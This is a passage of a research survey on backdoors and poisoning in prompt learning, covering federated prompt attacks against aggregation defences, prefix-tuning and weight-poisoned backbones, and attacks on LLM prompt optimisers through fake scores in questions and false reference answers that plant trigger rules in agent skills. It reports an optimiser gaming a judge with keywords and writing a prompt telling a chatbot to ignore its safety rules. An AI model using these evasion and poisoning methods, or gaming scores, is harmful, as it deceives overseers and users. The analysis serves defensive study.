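The second row is a trigger-only baseline. With an unpoisoned prompt, the patch still makes CLIP give the target label to about half the pictures. This part of the weakness comes from how the unmodified image encoder responds to an optimised patch. It would exist without any malicious client, and a server cannot remove it by rejecting suspicious prompts.

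Zhai and colleagues do not say clearly whether the malicious client still poisoned its prompt in the first row. It probably did, because Caltech101 has about 100 classes, so a patch with no effect should produce the target label only around 1% of the time. If so, a poisoned prompt with an untrained patch scores low, a trained patch alone scores higher, and a poisoned prompt with a trained patch scores higher than the other two combined. This fits the earlier example with similarities, in which the trigger closes most of the gap and the diluted change to the prompt closes the rest.

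The poisoned prompt still appears to matter a lot. With Krum, a defence that uses only the prompt closest to its neighbours, it raised the ASR from 25.17% to 84.71%. But the full attack also adjusts the patch in every round, while the second version uses the patch as it was before federated training, so some of the increase may come from a better patch. Testing the final patch with a prompt trained only by honest clients would show whether it does.

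The patch needs both terms of its loss. Matching only the text feature gave an attack success rate of 66.38%, and matching only the features inside the encoder gave 59.25%.

These experiments do not include a simpler attack. Every client receives the global prompt, so a client that trained honestly throughout could optimise a patch against the finished system. If this worked nearly as well as poisoning the prompt, poisoning would add little to the danger.

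### Why filters catch some attacks and miss others

Many server-side defences look for unusual uploads. Suppose 19 honest clients send values near 0.10 for one number in the prompt and a malicious client sends 2.10. The plain average is 0.20, but the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, stay near 0.10. If the malicious client instead sends 0.12, and some honest clients do too, the value doesn't stand out. It changes the plain average by only 0.001, but many such changes across the prompt may be enough for an attack with a strong trigger.

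The results for text prompts on Caltech101 show the same pattern:

| Rule | How the server combines prompts | A3FL: ASR | ShadowFPT: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages all of them | 64.6% | 92.4% |
| Krum | Uses the prompt closest to its neighbours | 0.2% | 84.7% |
| Trimmed mean | Discards extreme values of each number | 2.1% | 94.7% |
| Bucketing | Averages random groups of clients first | 91.6% | 92.8% |
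| LaSA | Thins out the updates and filters them | 0.1% | 90.8% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with very similar updates | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from the server's own data | 19.4% | 92.5% |
| FLAME | Groups clients, limits large updates and adds noise | 0.3% | 93.7% |
| CRFL | Limits the size of the prompt and adds noise | 0.0% | 87.8% |

A3FL needs a large change to the prompt, so most of the aggregation rules stop it, while ShadowFPT needs only a small one. Krum can even help an attacker who makes a small change, because it keeps only one client's prompt. If the malicious prompt is closest to its neighbours, its weight rises from 5% to 100%. Bucketing seems to have helped A3FL, perhaps because averaging a malicious prompt with honest ones hides it before the server checks for outliers.

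Differences among honest clients also make filtering harder. An office whose data covers only forests and rivers will train a different prompt from one whose data covers only factories and highways. A strict filter may reject honest clients with unusual data, but loosening it leaves room for an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues found equally uneven results for BadPromptFL. With the ViT-B/16 encoder and different classes at each client, MKrum, a variant of Krum, left the ASR at 83% or higher on all five datasets. A defence called Multi Metric, which combines several measures of how unusual an update is, reduced it to 2.1% on textures but left it at 87.8% on flowers. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the same defence left the ASR at 99.9% on satellite photographs.

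FoolsGold should work well against BadPromptFL, since clients that share a trigger may send similar updates. It reduced the attack success rate to 4.4% on flowers and 6.7% on UCF101. But clean accuracy fell to 57.3% and 52.5%, below the 71.3% and 66.8% that CLIP reaches with a handwritten prompt and no prompt training.

### SABRE-FL: looking at image features

Khan and colleagues use a defence called SABRE-FL to look for poisoned pictures instead of unusual prompts. It relies on the fact that a noise trigger can change the answer only by changing the picture's CLIP feature. Before federated training, the server adds triggers to pictures from Caltech101 and trains a small two-layer network to tell clean features from triggered ones. This training doesn't use the clients' own datasets.

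In each round, clients send the server their prompts and features of their training pictures. The detector checks every feature, and the server excludes the clients with the most flagged pictures. If the server assumes that two of eight clients are malicious, it excludes two.

The detector classified more than 90% of features correctly on five datasets that it had not trained on. These are the backdoor accuracies with 25% malicious clients:

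| Defence | Flowers | Pets | Textures | Aircraft | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% |
| Norm bounding | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

Norm bounding limits the size of each update, so it does little against updates of ordinary size in a harmful direction. SABRE-FL was the most effective defence on every dataset, and clean accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of the undefended level. Some of the remaining backdoor accuracy is unavoidable, because the measure counts pictures that already belong to the target class.

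Khan and colleagues explain the detector's success by assuming that a trigger moves each feature by some minimum distance. That assumption is not enough, because two clean factory photographs may be further apart than a factory photograph and its triggered copy, and the server has access to only one of the two versions. Triggered features must also differ from clean ones in a consistent way, and the experiments suggest that they do for this type of noise.

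The server also needs a rough estimate of how many clients are malicious. If the estimate is too high, the server excludes honest clients, although removing one or two extra ones barely affected clean accuracy. Underestimating was worse, with backdoor accuracy on textures rising to 25.5% when Khan and colleagues deliberately left four malicious clients in.

SABRE-FL became unreliable when clients had very different data. In the most uneven split, backdoor accuracy on aircraft was 81.3% without the defence and 89.6% with it. On food, SABRE-FL reduced it only from 56.7% to 37.3%. This is a serious limitation because regional offices and hospitals often have different kinds of data.

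Sending features also gives up some privacy. Khan and colleagues argue that features from a fixed encoder reveal less than raw pictures or gradients, but acknowledge that attackers may learn to reconstruct data from the features. Even without reconstruction, a server with CLIP's text encoder could compare each feature with written descriptions and learn roughly what a private picture shows.

Neither paper tests SABRE-FL against ShadowFPT. Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL but do not include it among their nine rules. Its detector learned to recognise faint noise, whereas ShadowFPT uses a patch that makes features resemble those of real target-class pictures. Training the detector on similar patches might help.

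More basically, the malicious client chooses which features to send. It could train its prompt on patched pictures and send features of clean ones, and the server cannot check that the features match the training data. Even if a detector excluded every malicious client, the patch itself would still affect CLIP. Without a poisoned prompt, the patch gave an average attack success rate of 49.75% on Caltech101.

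## Whether training fewer parameters makes poisoning easier

In most published comparisons, the effect of training a small prompt instead of the whole model depends on when the backdoor is planted. Training fewer parameters makes it harder for poisoned data to plant a backdoor while the victim adapts a clean backbone, but easier for a backdoor already in the backbone to survive the adaptation.

### What a prefix can change in an attention head

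A language model moves information between words through attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives every position j that it can read a score s_j and takes a vector v_j, the value, from it. Its output o is a weighted average of the values:

$$o=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j,\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Now put one trained vector in front of the text, with score s_0 and value v_0. The sum in the formula above equals Z · o, so the new output is

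$$o_{\text{new}}=\frac{e^{s_0}v_0+Z\,o}{e^{s_0}+Z}=a\,v_0+(1-a)\,o,\qquad a=\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+Z}$$

When a prefix is added, an attention head's output becomes a mixture of the prefix's value and the original output. Suppose three words have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 1, so the head gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. A prefix with an exponentiated score of 10 takes half the attention and leaves the words with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio. Full fine-tuning can change it, because it changes the matrices that produce the scores.

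*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* describes prefix tuning as a similar mixture. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use this description in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to work out what a prefix can learn. A longer prefix can push the output in more directions, one for each vector. But in practice, they found that the prefix vectors received nearly the same shares of attention whatever the input, so the extra directions went largely unused.

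They then tested small transformers on lists of numbers. The four known tasks in the table are sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each number.

| New task | Tasks in pretraining | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy when weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | Ascending order only | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
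| Any one of the four known tasks | All four | 90% to 98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| Sort in ascending order, then add one | All four | 93% | Not reported |
| Count how often each number occurs | All four | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

A prefix could select a skill from pretraining or combine two such skills, but it couldn't teach the model to count. The last row is the most useful for judging whether the number of parameters matters, because the prefix and LoRA trained the same number of parameters. LoRA succeeded because of where its parameters were in the model.

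### How far the limit reaches

The fixed ratios hold only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the mixture and notes that a prefix in a lower layer changes the scores and values in the layers above. Petrov and colleagues also show this in a simplified two-layer model. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's scores that each depend on only one of the two words being scored, while full fine-tuning can also change how the score depends on both words together.

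This helps explain a result in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), where prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of real language models. Longer prefixes caused larger changes. When the text is long compared with the prefix, *a* is usually small and the prefix has less influence.

Theoretical results also support both sides. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some datasets are impossible to learn by adding a prompt to a fixed single-layer transformer. But Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one trained vector can select any mapping from an input word to an output word. That model's weights treat the vector as a lookup table, and ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such weights. What a prompt can do therefore depends heavily on the backbone.

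Petrov and colleagues mostly used toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version replaces "strictly" with "potentially". *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) has results in line with their experiments. In its tests, soft prefixes consistently improved predictions but could not adapt a model pretrained on single random coins to a mixture of two coins.

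### What this means for a trigger

None of these experiments planted a backdoor, but the mixture suggests that a backdoor's trigger would have to change the original output o or the weight a in at least one head. If it changes neither, adding a fixed prefix cannot make the answers differ. A prompt can only amplify a difference that the fixed layers already produce between clean and triggered inputs, or send it elsewhere in the network.

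A rare trigger word easily meets this condition because it has its own vector in the model's table, so the head can give the prefix a different score at that position. Suppose Z is 9 everywhere. At ordinary words, the prefix's score is 0, which becomes 1 after exponentiation, so a is 0.1. At the trigger word, the score is 3, which becomes about 20, so a rises to 0.69. The head's output at that position is then mostly the prefix's value, and later layers can carry it to the blank where the model predicts the label.

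The other half of the backdoor, producing the target output, is also easy, since a model that classifies film reviews can already produce the word "great". Petrov and colleagues suggest that prefixes "might be unable to steer the model towards new adversarial behaviors", but a backdoor in a classifier only needs to make the model give one of its existing outputs for the wrong input. PPT's near-perfect attack success rates (ASRs) fit this explanation.

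The limit should matter more for triggers that require a new skill. If the trigger were a sentence in which some word occurs exactly three times, a prompt would have difficulty learning it on a backbone that cannot count repeated words. Full fine-tuning or LoRA might teach the backbone to count, and so to recognize the trigger. The small capacity of a prompt therefore restricts which triggers an attacker can use, but it does not prevent all backdoors.

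### Planting a backdoor with the same poisoned data

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) came close to varying only the number of trained parameters. Their attacker controls only the training data, publishing a poisoned dataset that the victim uses to adapt RoBERTa-base. The datasets covered film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hate speech, and the triggers were either meaningless words or an unusual sentence structure.

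Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, Adapter and prefix tuning, but generated each method's trainable parameters with a small extra network. They varied the width of this network's middle layer, the bottleneck, from 256 to 1. For Adapter with trigger words on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered the ASR from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. The ASR also dropped for LoRA and prefix tuning.

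The more resistant system trained more parameters, so this result is not strong evidence that training fewer parameters makes a backdoor harder to plant. The last layer of the extra network has one trained parameter for every combination of a bottleneck value and an adapter parameter. With a bottleneck of 4, the victim therefore trains at least four times as many parameters as with an ordinary adapter. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA and Adapter, which train fewer parameters, did not protect well against the attack.

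The bottleneck does not restrict the final adapter much either. Even if the bottleneck is a single number, the last layer can multiply that number by a different trained weight for each adapter parameter, so training could still produce almost any adapter. A narrow bottleneck probably slows training, because fewer weights contribute to each change in the adapter.

Other experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this explanation. When the victim fine-tuned all of RoBERTa's weights, cutting training from ten epochs to one or two, or lowering the learning rate, also reduced the ASR sharply in most cases, while clean accuracy changed little. They argue that the model learns the patterns shared by most examples first and the trigger later, so stopping in between gives a useful model without the backdoor. The exception was the sentence-structure trigger on AG News, where shorter or slower training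 did little to reduce the ASR. They suggest that this trigger changes news articles so much that the model learns it early.

*Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024) makes a more direct comparison. With the same poisoned examples, attacks on OPT, an open language model, had an ASR of nearly 100% after full fine-tuning but a much lower one when the victim trained only a few parameters. ProAttack's ASR, for example, averaged 44.6% across methods that train few parameters. Adding more poisoned examples raised the ASR, but it stayed below that of full fine-tuning. This is evidence against the claim that training fewer parameters makes poisoning easier, at least for attackers who control only the data.

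But this protection is not reliable. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as its trigger, so the attacker does not need to insert unusual words. On the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma-3-4B, the attack succeeded 96.9% of the time after full fine-tuning and remained effective with parameter-efficient methods. Transformers already encode the position of each word, so learning a length trigger should need little new capacity.

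### SCOUT's comparison with LoRA

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *SCOUT*, a paper mainly about a defence. They trained most of their models with LoRA on datasets with 5% to 10% of the examples poisoned, then repeated experiments with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised average clean accuracy across the classification tasks by 6.3 points and also raised the attack success rate (ASR).

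Afane and colleagues describe the increase in ASR but give no figures for it in the main text. Some attacks had little room for an increase. With LoRA, the rare-word trigger already had an ASR of 100% on SST-2 with MobileBERT, a small language model. The sentence-structure trigger had an ASR of 67.3% on the same model and dataset, so full fine-tuning could have raised it more.

The gain in clean accuracy suggests that the LoRA models had learned the ordinary task less fully. They may have learned less of the backdoor for the same reason, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. It would be fairer to train both versions to the same clean accuracy before comparing their ASR.

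LoRA is also not a prompt. As *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, it replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W'=W+AB$$

where A and B are two thin matrices that training can change. For a matrix of 768 by 768 at rank 16, the rank in SCOUT's experiments, A and B together have 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. But they can change how a head scores one word relative to another, which a prefix in the same layer cannot do. SCOUT's result is therefore evidence about the number of trained weights and says little about prompts in particular.

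Experiments on prompts have produced mixed results. Longer prompts helped the PPT attack at low poisoning rates, which counts against the claim that training fewer parameters makes poisoning easier, but TrojFSP worked better with the backdoor in a single vector. The tests on medical models and those with random label errors also did not show that small prompts are consistently more vulnerable.

On balance, the evidence suggests that training fewer parameters does not make it easier to plant a backdoor through data, but it does not show that small prompts are safe. The amount of training, the type of trigger and the features the backbone already computes can each matter more than the parameter count.

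### BToP: a backdoor planted before the task exists

The answer is different when the attacker tampers with the backbone. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who releases a poisoned language model without knowing what others will use it for. The attack, BToP, targets systems that classify a text by filling in a blank.

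The attacker cannot train the model to output a particular label, because the victim has not chosen any labels yet. BToP instead links each trigger t_i to a fixed vector v_i. If m(x, t_i) is the model's output vector at the blank when text x contains the trigger, the attacker minimises

$$L=L_{\text{pretrain}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert m(x,t_i)-v_i\rVert$$

where K is the number of triggers and D is a set of ordinary texts. The first term is the usual pretraining loss, which keeps the model useful. The second makes the output at the blank almost independent of the text whenever a trigger is present.

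When the victim later trains the model to classify news as real or fake, each fixed vector comes to produce one of the two labels. The attacker uses six triggers, and any two of their vectors are either opposite or at right angles. Opposite vectors tend to produce different labels, so for any given text, at least one trigger will probably produce the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-large with one pass over 30,000 sentences. They then trained it as a victim would on six tasks, including detecting fake reviews and hate speech and classifying news by topic, usually with 16 examples per class. The attack success rate was between 98.1% and 100%. An attack counted as successful if any of six triggers changed a correct answer, which is easier than producing a chosen label with a single trigger.

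The victims in BToP used handwritten prompts and fine-tuned the whole model, so its results are not evidence about models with fixed weights. The backdoor survived even though training could change every parameter, probably because a few dozen examples do not change the weights much. However, it also survived training on 128 examples per class.

Xu and colleagues also searched for triggers in the clean RoBERTa-large. Their most effective set of five-word triggers had an average ASR of 49.9% on the same kind of system, compared with about 18% for random words. They then tested conventional fine-tuning, which adds a new classifier instead of having the model predict a word in a blank. Triggers from a similar search had an average ASR of about 9% there, compared with 7% for random words.

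Both systems trained all of the model's parameters, so the number of trained parameters can't explain this difference. The prompt-based system kept using the word predictions the model had learned in pretraining, and triggers that disrupted those predictions still worked after fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because the two trigger searches had to disrupt different outputs.

### Weight poisoning and fixed backbones

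The strongest support for the claim comes from Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors in the weights of several language models, then adapted each poisoned model on clean data in different ways. In the more realistic version, the attacker does not have the victim's dataset and uses a similar one, such as IMDb instead of SST-2. These are the ASRs after clean training on SST-2:

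| Backbone and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
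| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% |

The attack success rate was higher after prompt tuning than after full fine-tuning in all nine cases. Zhao, Gan and colleagues do not report how often the triggers worked on models with clean weights, so it is unclear how much of each rate is due to the backdoor. This matters most for the sentence-structure trigger, which rewrites the text and could change the answer even without a backdoor.

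The backdoor survives prompt tuning because it is in weights that the victim never changes. Full fine-tuning on clean data can overwrite it by accident, as honest clients' updates can in federated training, because fitting the weights to the new task may also change the ones that connect the trigger to the attacker's label. A new prompt changes only the input to those weights, which might weaken the backdoor, but clean training does not optimize for that.

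*Obliviate* (2024) illustrates this with a RoBERTa backdoor that, like BToP, ties a trigger to a fixed output vector. After parameter-efficient training, the model's output for triggered text was still close to the attacker's vector. Full fine-tuning moved the output far enough away for the model to predict the correct label.

Training more prompt parameters sometimes lowered the attack success rate (ASR) as well. The average ASR on RoBERTa was 90.4% with P-tuning v1, which trains vectors only at the input, and 58.8% with P-tuning v2, which trains them at every layer. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of parameters, but the different placement of the vectors could also explain it. On BERT, the gap between the two methods was only about 4 points.

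Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors either. When the attacker had the victim's own dataset, LLaMA's fixed-sentence backdoor had an ASR of 99.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the first version. This may be because a model that already fits the victim's data has small errors on it, so further training barely changes the weights. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning reduced the ASR of LLaMA's rare-word backdoor to 36.0% in the same setting.

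Attackers can also prepare the backbone for victims who will train only a few parameters. *PETA* (2023) reports that this works with several triggers and tuning methods, even when the attacker knows only part of the victim's training process.

All these attackers control the backbone, so their results support the claim that prompt tuning is worse at removing an existing backdoor, but not that poisoned examples have more influence on a prompt. The mapping agency's choice depends on what it trusts. If it has the original CLIP weights but buys photographs from strangers, keeping the backbone fixed limits what the photographs can change. If it trusts its photographs but downloaded the backbone from an unknown source, training a new prompt will probably leave any backdoor in place.

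## Prompts written by language models from scored feedback

Training a soft prompt requires the backbone's weights, but companies keep the weights of many of the strongest language models private and offer only online access. Developers who use these models can have a language model write the prompt instead. The model proposes an instruction, the developer's software tests it on examples and scores the results, and the model then rewrites the instruction. This process relies on text and scores instead of gradients, so an attacker may only need to write a convincing sentence or change a score to steer the prompt.

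### One round of rewriting

Suppose the mapping agency runs a chatbot for its customers, starting with a one-line prompt that tells it to be helpful. A second language model, the optimiser, improves this prompt in rounds. An attacker can interfere at almost every step:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of ten questions using the current prompt. If the agency takes these from real customers, an attacker can send some of them.
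2. The software compares the chatbot's answers with reference answers. An attacker who contributed to the agency's question set can supply false ones.
3. A scoring model may rate each answer with a number. If it runs on another company's servers, an attacker who breaks into them can change the scores.
4. A critic, usually another language model, may also explain in words what was wrong. An attacker can try to plant false criticism.
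5. The optimiser receives the prompt, questions, answers, scores and criticism as one long text and writes a new prompt. Some systems keep the new prompt only if it scores better on separate validation questions, which an attacker may also have poisoned.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two optimisers that differ in what they use and what they change. GEPA shows a language model the current instruction with recent failures, their scores and written feedback. MIPROv2 also chooses worked examples to include, so a poisoned example could be copied into the prompt word for word.

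TextGrad, another optimiser, calls its written feedback a "textual gradient". It asks a language model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and then for a new prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether this feedback behaves like a gradient. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and replaced the correct answers in the training questions with wrong ones. Training with real gradients would teach a model the wrong answers. In these tests, accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly, and even 100 rounds on the same wrong answers did not teach the model to give them.

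Melcer and colleagues think this is because the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely uses anything specific to one question. Their tests could have missed small effects, especially the tests with a validation step, which they ran only five times per setting.

Scores can also mislead an optimiser when there is no attacker. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a language model scored the explanations that another model gave for its answers. The optimiser found that certain keywords raised the score, so it rewrote the prompt to put a block of them before every explanation. This raised the scores without improving the explanations.

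### Harmful questions and harmful scores

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the questions with attacks on the scores in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*. In their study, the attacker wants a prompt that makes the chatbot comply with harmful requests, but cannot change the model or the optimiser's code.

The requests came from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse dangerous tasks. The researchers optimised the prompt on 100 requests and tested it on 300. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. TextGrad ran for 50 rounds with ten requests in each, and a separate model scored the answers for helpfulness.

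In these experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the chatbot carried out. It does not involve a trigger or a target label, so it is not comparable with the ASR of a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues measured it after every round and report ΔASR, the highest value minus the starting value:

| What the optimiser received | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
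|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests, scores from a different helpfulness model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmful requests, correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful requests, harmfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the optimiser Trace | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Harmful requests alone made the chatbot slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse such requests, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. The helpfulness score probably partly rewarded refusals, because two other scoring models, which separate helpfulness from safety more strictly, gave increases of 0.16 and 0.18. The attack was the same in those two cases, so the difference came from the developer's choice of scoring model.

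In the strongest attack, the attacker replaced the helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores. The optimiser still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but it wrote prompts that got higher harmfulness scores, including one that told the chatbot to ignore its safety rules. At the highest attack success rate (ASR), 0.54, the chatbot carried out about 162 of the 300 test requests, compared with about 21 at the start.

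These figures describe the worst of 50 prompts. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because a developer might stop after any round. The average harmfulness score over the whole run was much lower, at 0.18 with TextGrad and 0.08 with Trace. Trace also started at 0.08, so most of its prompts were probably about as safe as the first one, and the 0.53 was probably a brief peak. A developer who stopped at a random round would usually get a much less harmful prompt than the one scored in the table.

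### A fake score inside the question

Few attackers can take over a scoring service, so the fake-reward attack instead adds text that looks like the optimiser's own feedback to the end of a question. The attacker gives high scores to requests that tend to produce harmful answers and low scores to harmless requests. Because the optimiser receives questions and scores in the same text, it can treat the fake scores as real and rewrite the prompt to encourage harmful answers.

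The attacker does not need access to the scoring model, but does need to know roughly which requests work. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker could find out by sending questions to the public chatbot and noting which ones it answers. These are the results with TextGrad:

| Fake-reward attack | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|
| With helpfulness scores | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| With correctness scores | 0.56 | 0.48 |
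| With helpfulness scores, 10% of questions from HarmBench | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| With helpfulness scores and the highlighting defence | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Harmful questions did little damage by themselves when the developer used the original helpfulness score, but a question can also contain fake feedback. With correctness scores, fake feedback in the questions did as much damage as full control of the real scores. Attacking questions is therefore less distinct from attacking feedback than the paper's main comparison suggests.

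The third row is meant to be more realistic, since 90% of the questions came from a mostly harmless dataset. Zhao and colleagues compare its ΔASR of 0.10 with the −0.02 from the run without fake scores. But that run used only harmful requests, which had led the optimiser to add safety instructions. With mostly harmless questions, the optimiser might have added fewer such instructions even without an attack. A run with the same mix of questions and no fake scores would show how much of the 0.10 came from the attack.

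The highlighting defence puts a marker at the start and end of every question, so the optimiser can tell that a fake score is part of the question. It reduced ΔASR from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without an attack. The defence adds almost no overhead, but some of the effect remains, and it can't help if the real scores are false. An attacker who knew the markers could also try to imitate them, which these experiments did not test.

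### False reference answers that create a backdoor

Studies from 2026 use the same kind of loop to plant backdoors with triggers. Most of them attack agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools and save what they learn as skills. A skill is a prompt containing written instructions that the agent reloads for later tasks.

In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a skill after each batch of tasks and keeps the edits if validation scores improve. The attacker could only contribute tasks and reference answers. The attack added a made-up marker to 120 of 400 quiz questions and replaced their correct answers with a fixed phrase. SkillOpt then counted the model's correct answers to these questions as failures. In response, the optimiser wrote a rule to give the phrase whenever the marker appeared.

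The attack worked in all three runs with GPT-5.6 Luna. With the final skill, the model gave the phrase on all 200 new questions with the marker and on none of the 200 without it. With the original skill, the marker never produced the phrase. Clean accuracy in one run was 169 out of 200, compared with 171 after optimisation without an attack.

The validation step did not stop the attack, even though all the validation questions were clean. SkillOpt accepts or rejects edits as a group, so a harmless-looking rule can get through if another edit improves the score. In a separate test, Koh and colleagues found that the backdoor rule alone left the validation score at 0.17, while a useful edit raised it to 0.37. The two edits together scored 0.38 and passed every time.

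Poisoning fewer questions gave unpredictable results. The attack succeeded in one run with 5 of 50 questions poisoned, but failed in another with 20 of 200. It also failed completely on spreadsheet tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to write a phrase into a particular cell. SkillOpt's optimiser is instructed not to copy task-specific values, so it never wrote a rule with the exact cell and phrase. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, one run out of three kept the rule, which then worked on 32 of 40 triggered spreadsheets.

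### Searching for better poisoned tasks

An attacker with a copy of the optimisation software can improve the poisoned tasks before submitting them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, do this with BadEvolve, which adds 20 tasks that share a passage describing what the agent should do when a trigger appears. The attacker runs the whole learning process on a stand-in agent, tests the resulting skills and has a language model rewrite the passage.

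This is the two-level poisoning problem in text form, and the attacker solves it by trial and error instead of with gradients. The success rate alone does not show why an attack failed, so BadEvolve checks whether the agent wrote the rule into a skill, loaded that skill, followed the rule and produced the intended result. It records and undoes rewrites that weaken the attack.

With Kimi-K2.5 as the agent's model, the ASR averaged 79.6% across four learning frameworks and three datasets, ranging from 59.3% to 100%. A simpler search that used the same evidence but not these checks averaged 27.8%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, though by almost 6 points in one case. The attacker did not need to know the victim's model, since stand-ins built on other models gave an average ASR of 84.6% in a smaller set of tests.

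Two other attacks resemble attacks on trained prompts. *OEP* (2026) uses correct but unusual cases, from which the agent draws overly general rules, so it is a text counterpart of clean-label poisoning. *CPInj* attacks a version of TextGrad in which several clients improve a prompt together, as in federated prompt learning. The server cannot average sentences, so it must merge the clients' texts, and a malicious instruction from one client can spread to the shared prompt.

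### Compared with soft prompts

A person can read a prompt written by a language model. The final skills in the experiments by Koh and colleagues were between 629 and 1,562 words long and stated the backdoor rule openly. The wording helped explain which inputs activated the backdoor. In one run, the rule named only the exact marker, and similar markers almost never activated it. In another, the rule covered a family of markers, and two that the optimiser had never seen activated it every time. Deleting the rule removed the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. A soft prompt can't be fixed this way because it has no readable sentences to delete.

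But readers can miss a harmful rule. When Lin and colleagues made agents give wrong answers, the skills described the harmful step as an ordinary part of solving the task. Wahi (2026) also points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that people can inspect a written prompt but may not be able to predict how a small change in wording will affect the model.

A language model can replace an entire written prompt after reading one false score or comment, whereas averaging and a small learning rate limit how far one example can move a soft prompt in a single step. *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback on answers that were already correct sharply reduced accuracy.

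Melcer and colleagues traced one such change to a false comment. In a logic puzzle about who was lying, the correct answer for one character was "unknown", but the critic wrote that all three characters were telling the truth. The optimiser generalised this error to all such puzzles. The feedback on that batch stated that they always have definite answers, and the new prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" too early. This happened to raise accuracy, because "unknown" was usually wrong.

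This seems to conflict with their finding that wrong reference answers did little harm. The difference may depend on whether the optimiser can put the error into words. To learn from wrong answers to science questions, it would have to find a rule connecting them, and there was no obvious one. A marker that always appears with the same phrase is easy to describe, and so is a critic's claim that every puzzle has a definite answer.

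## Detecting and removing poisoned prompts

A reader can sometimes spot a backdoor rule in a written prompt and delete it. Soft and visual prompts contain only numbers, so defenders have to look for traces of the backdoor in the training data, the prompt's numbers, the backbone or the run-time inputs. Only a few published defences have been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it.

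### Filtering the training data

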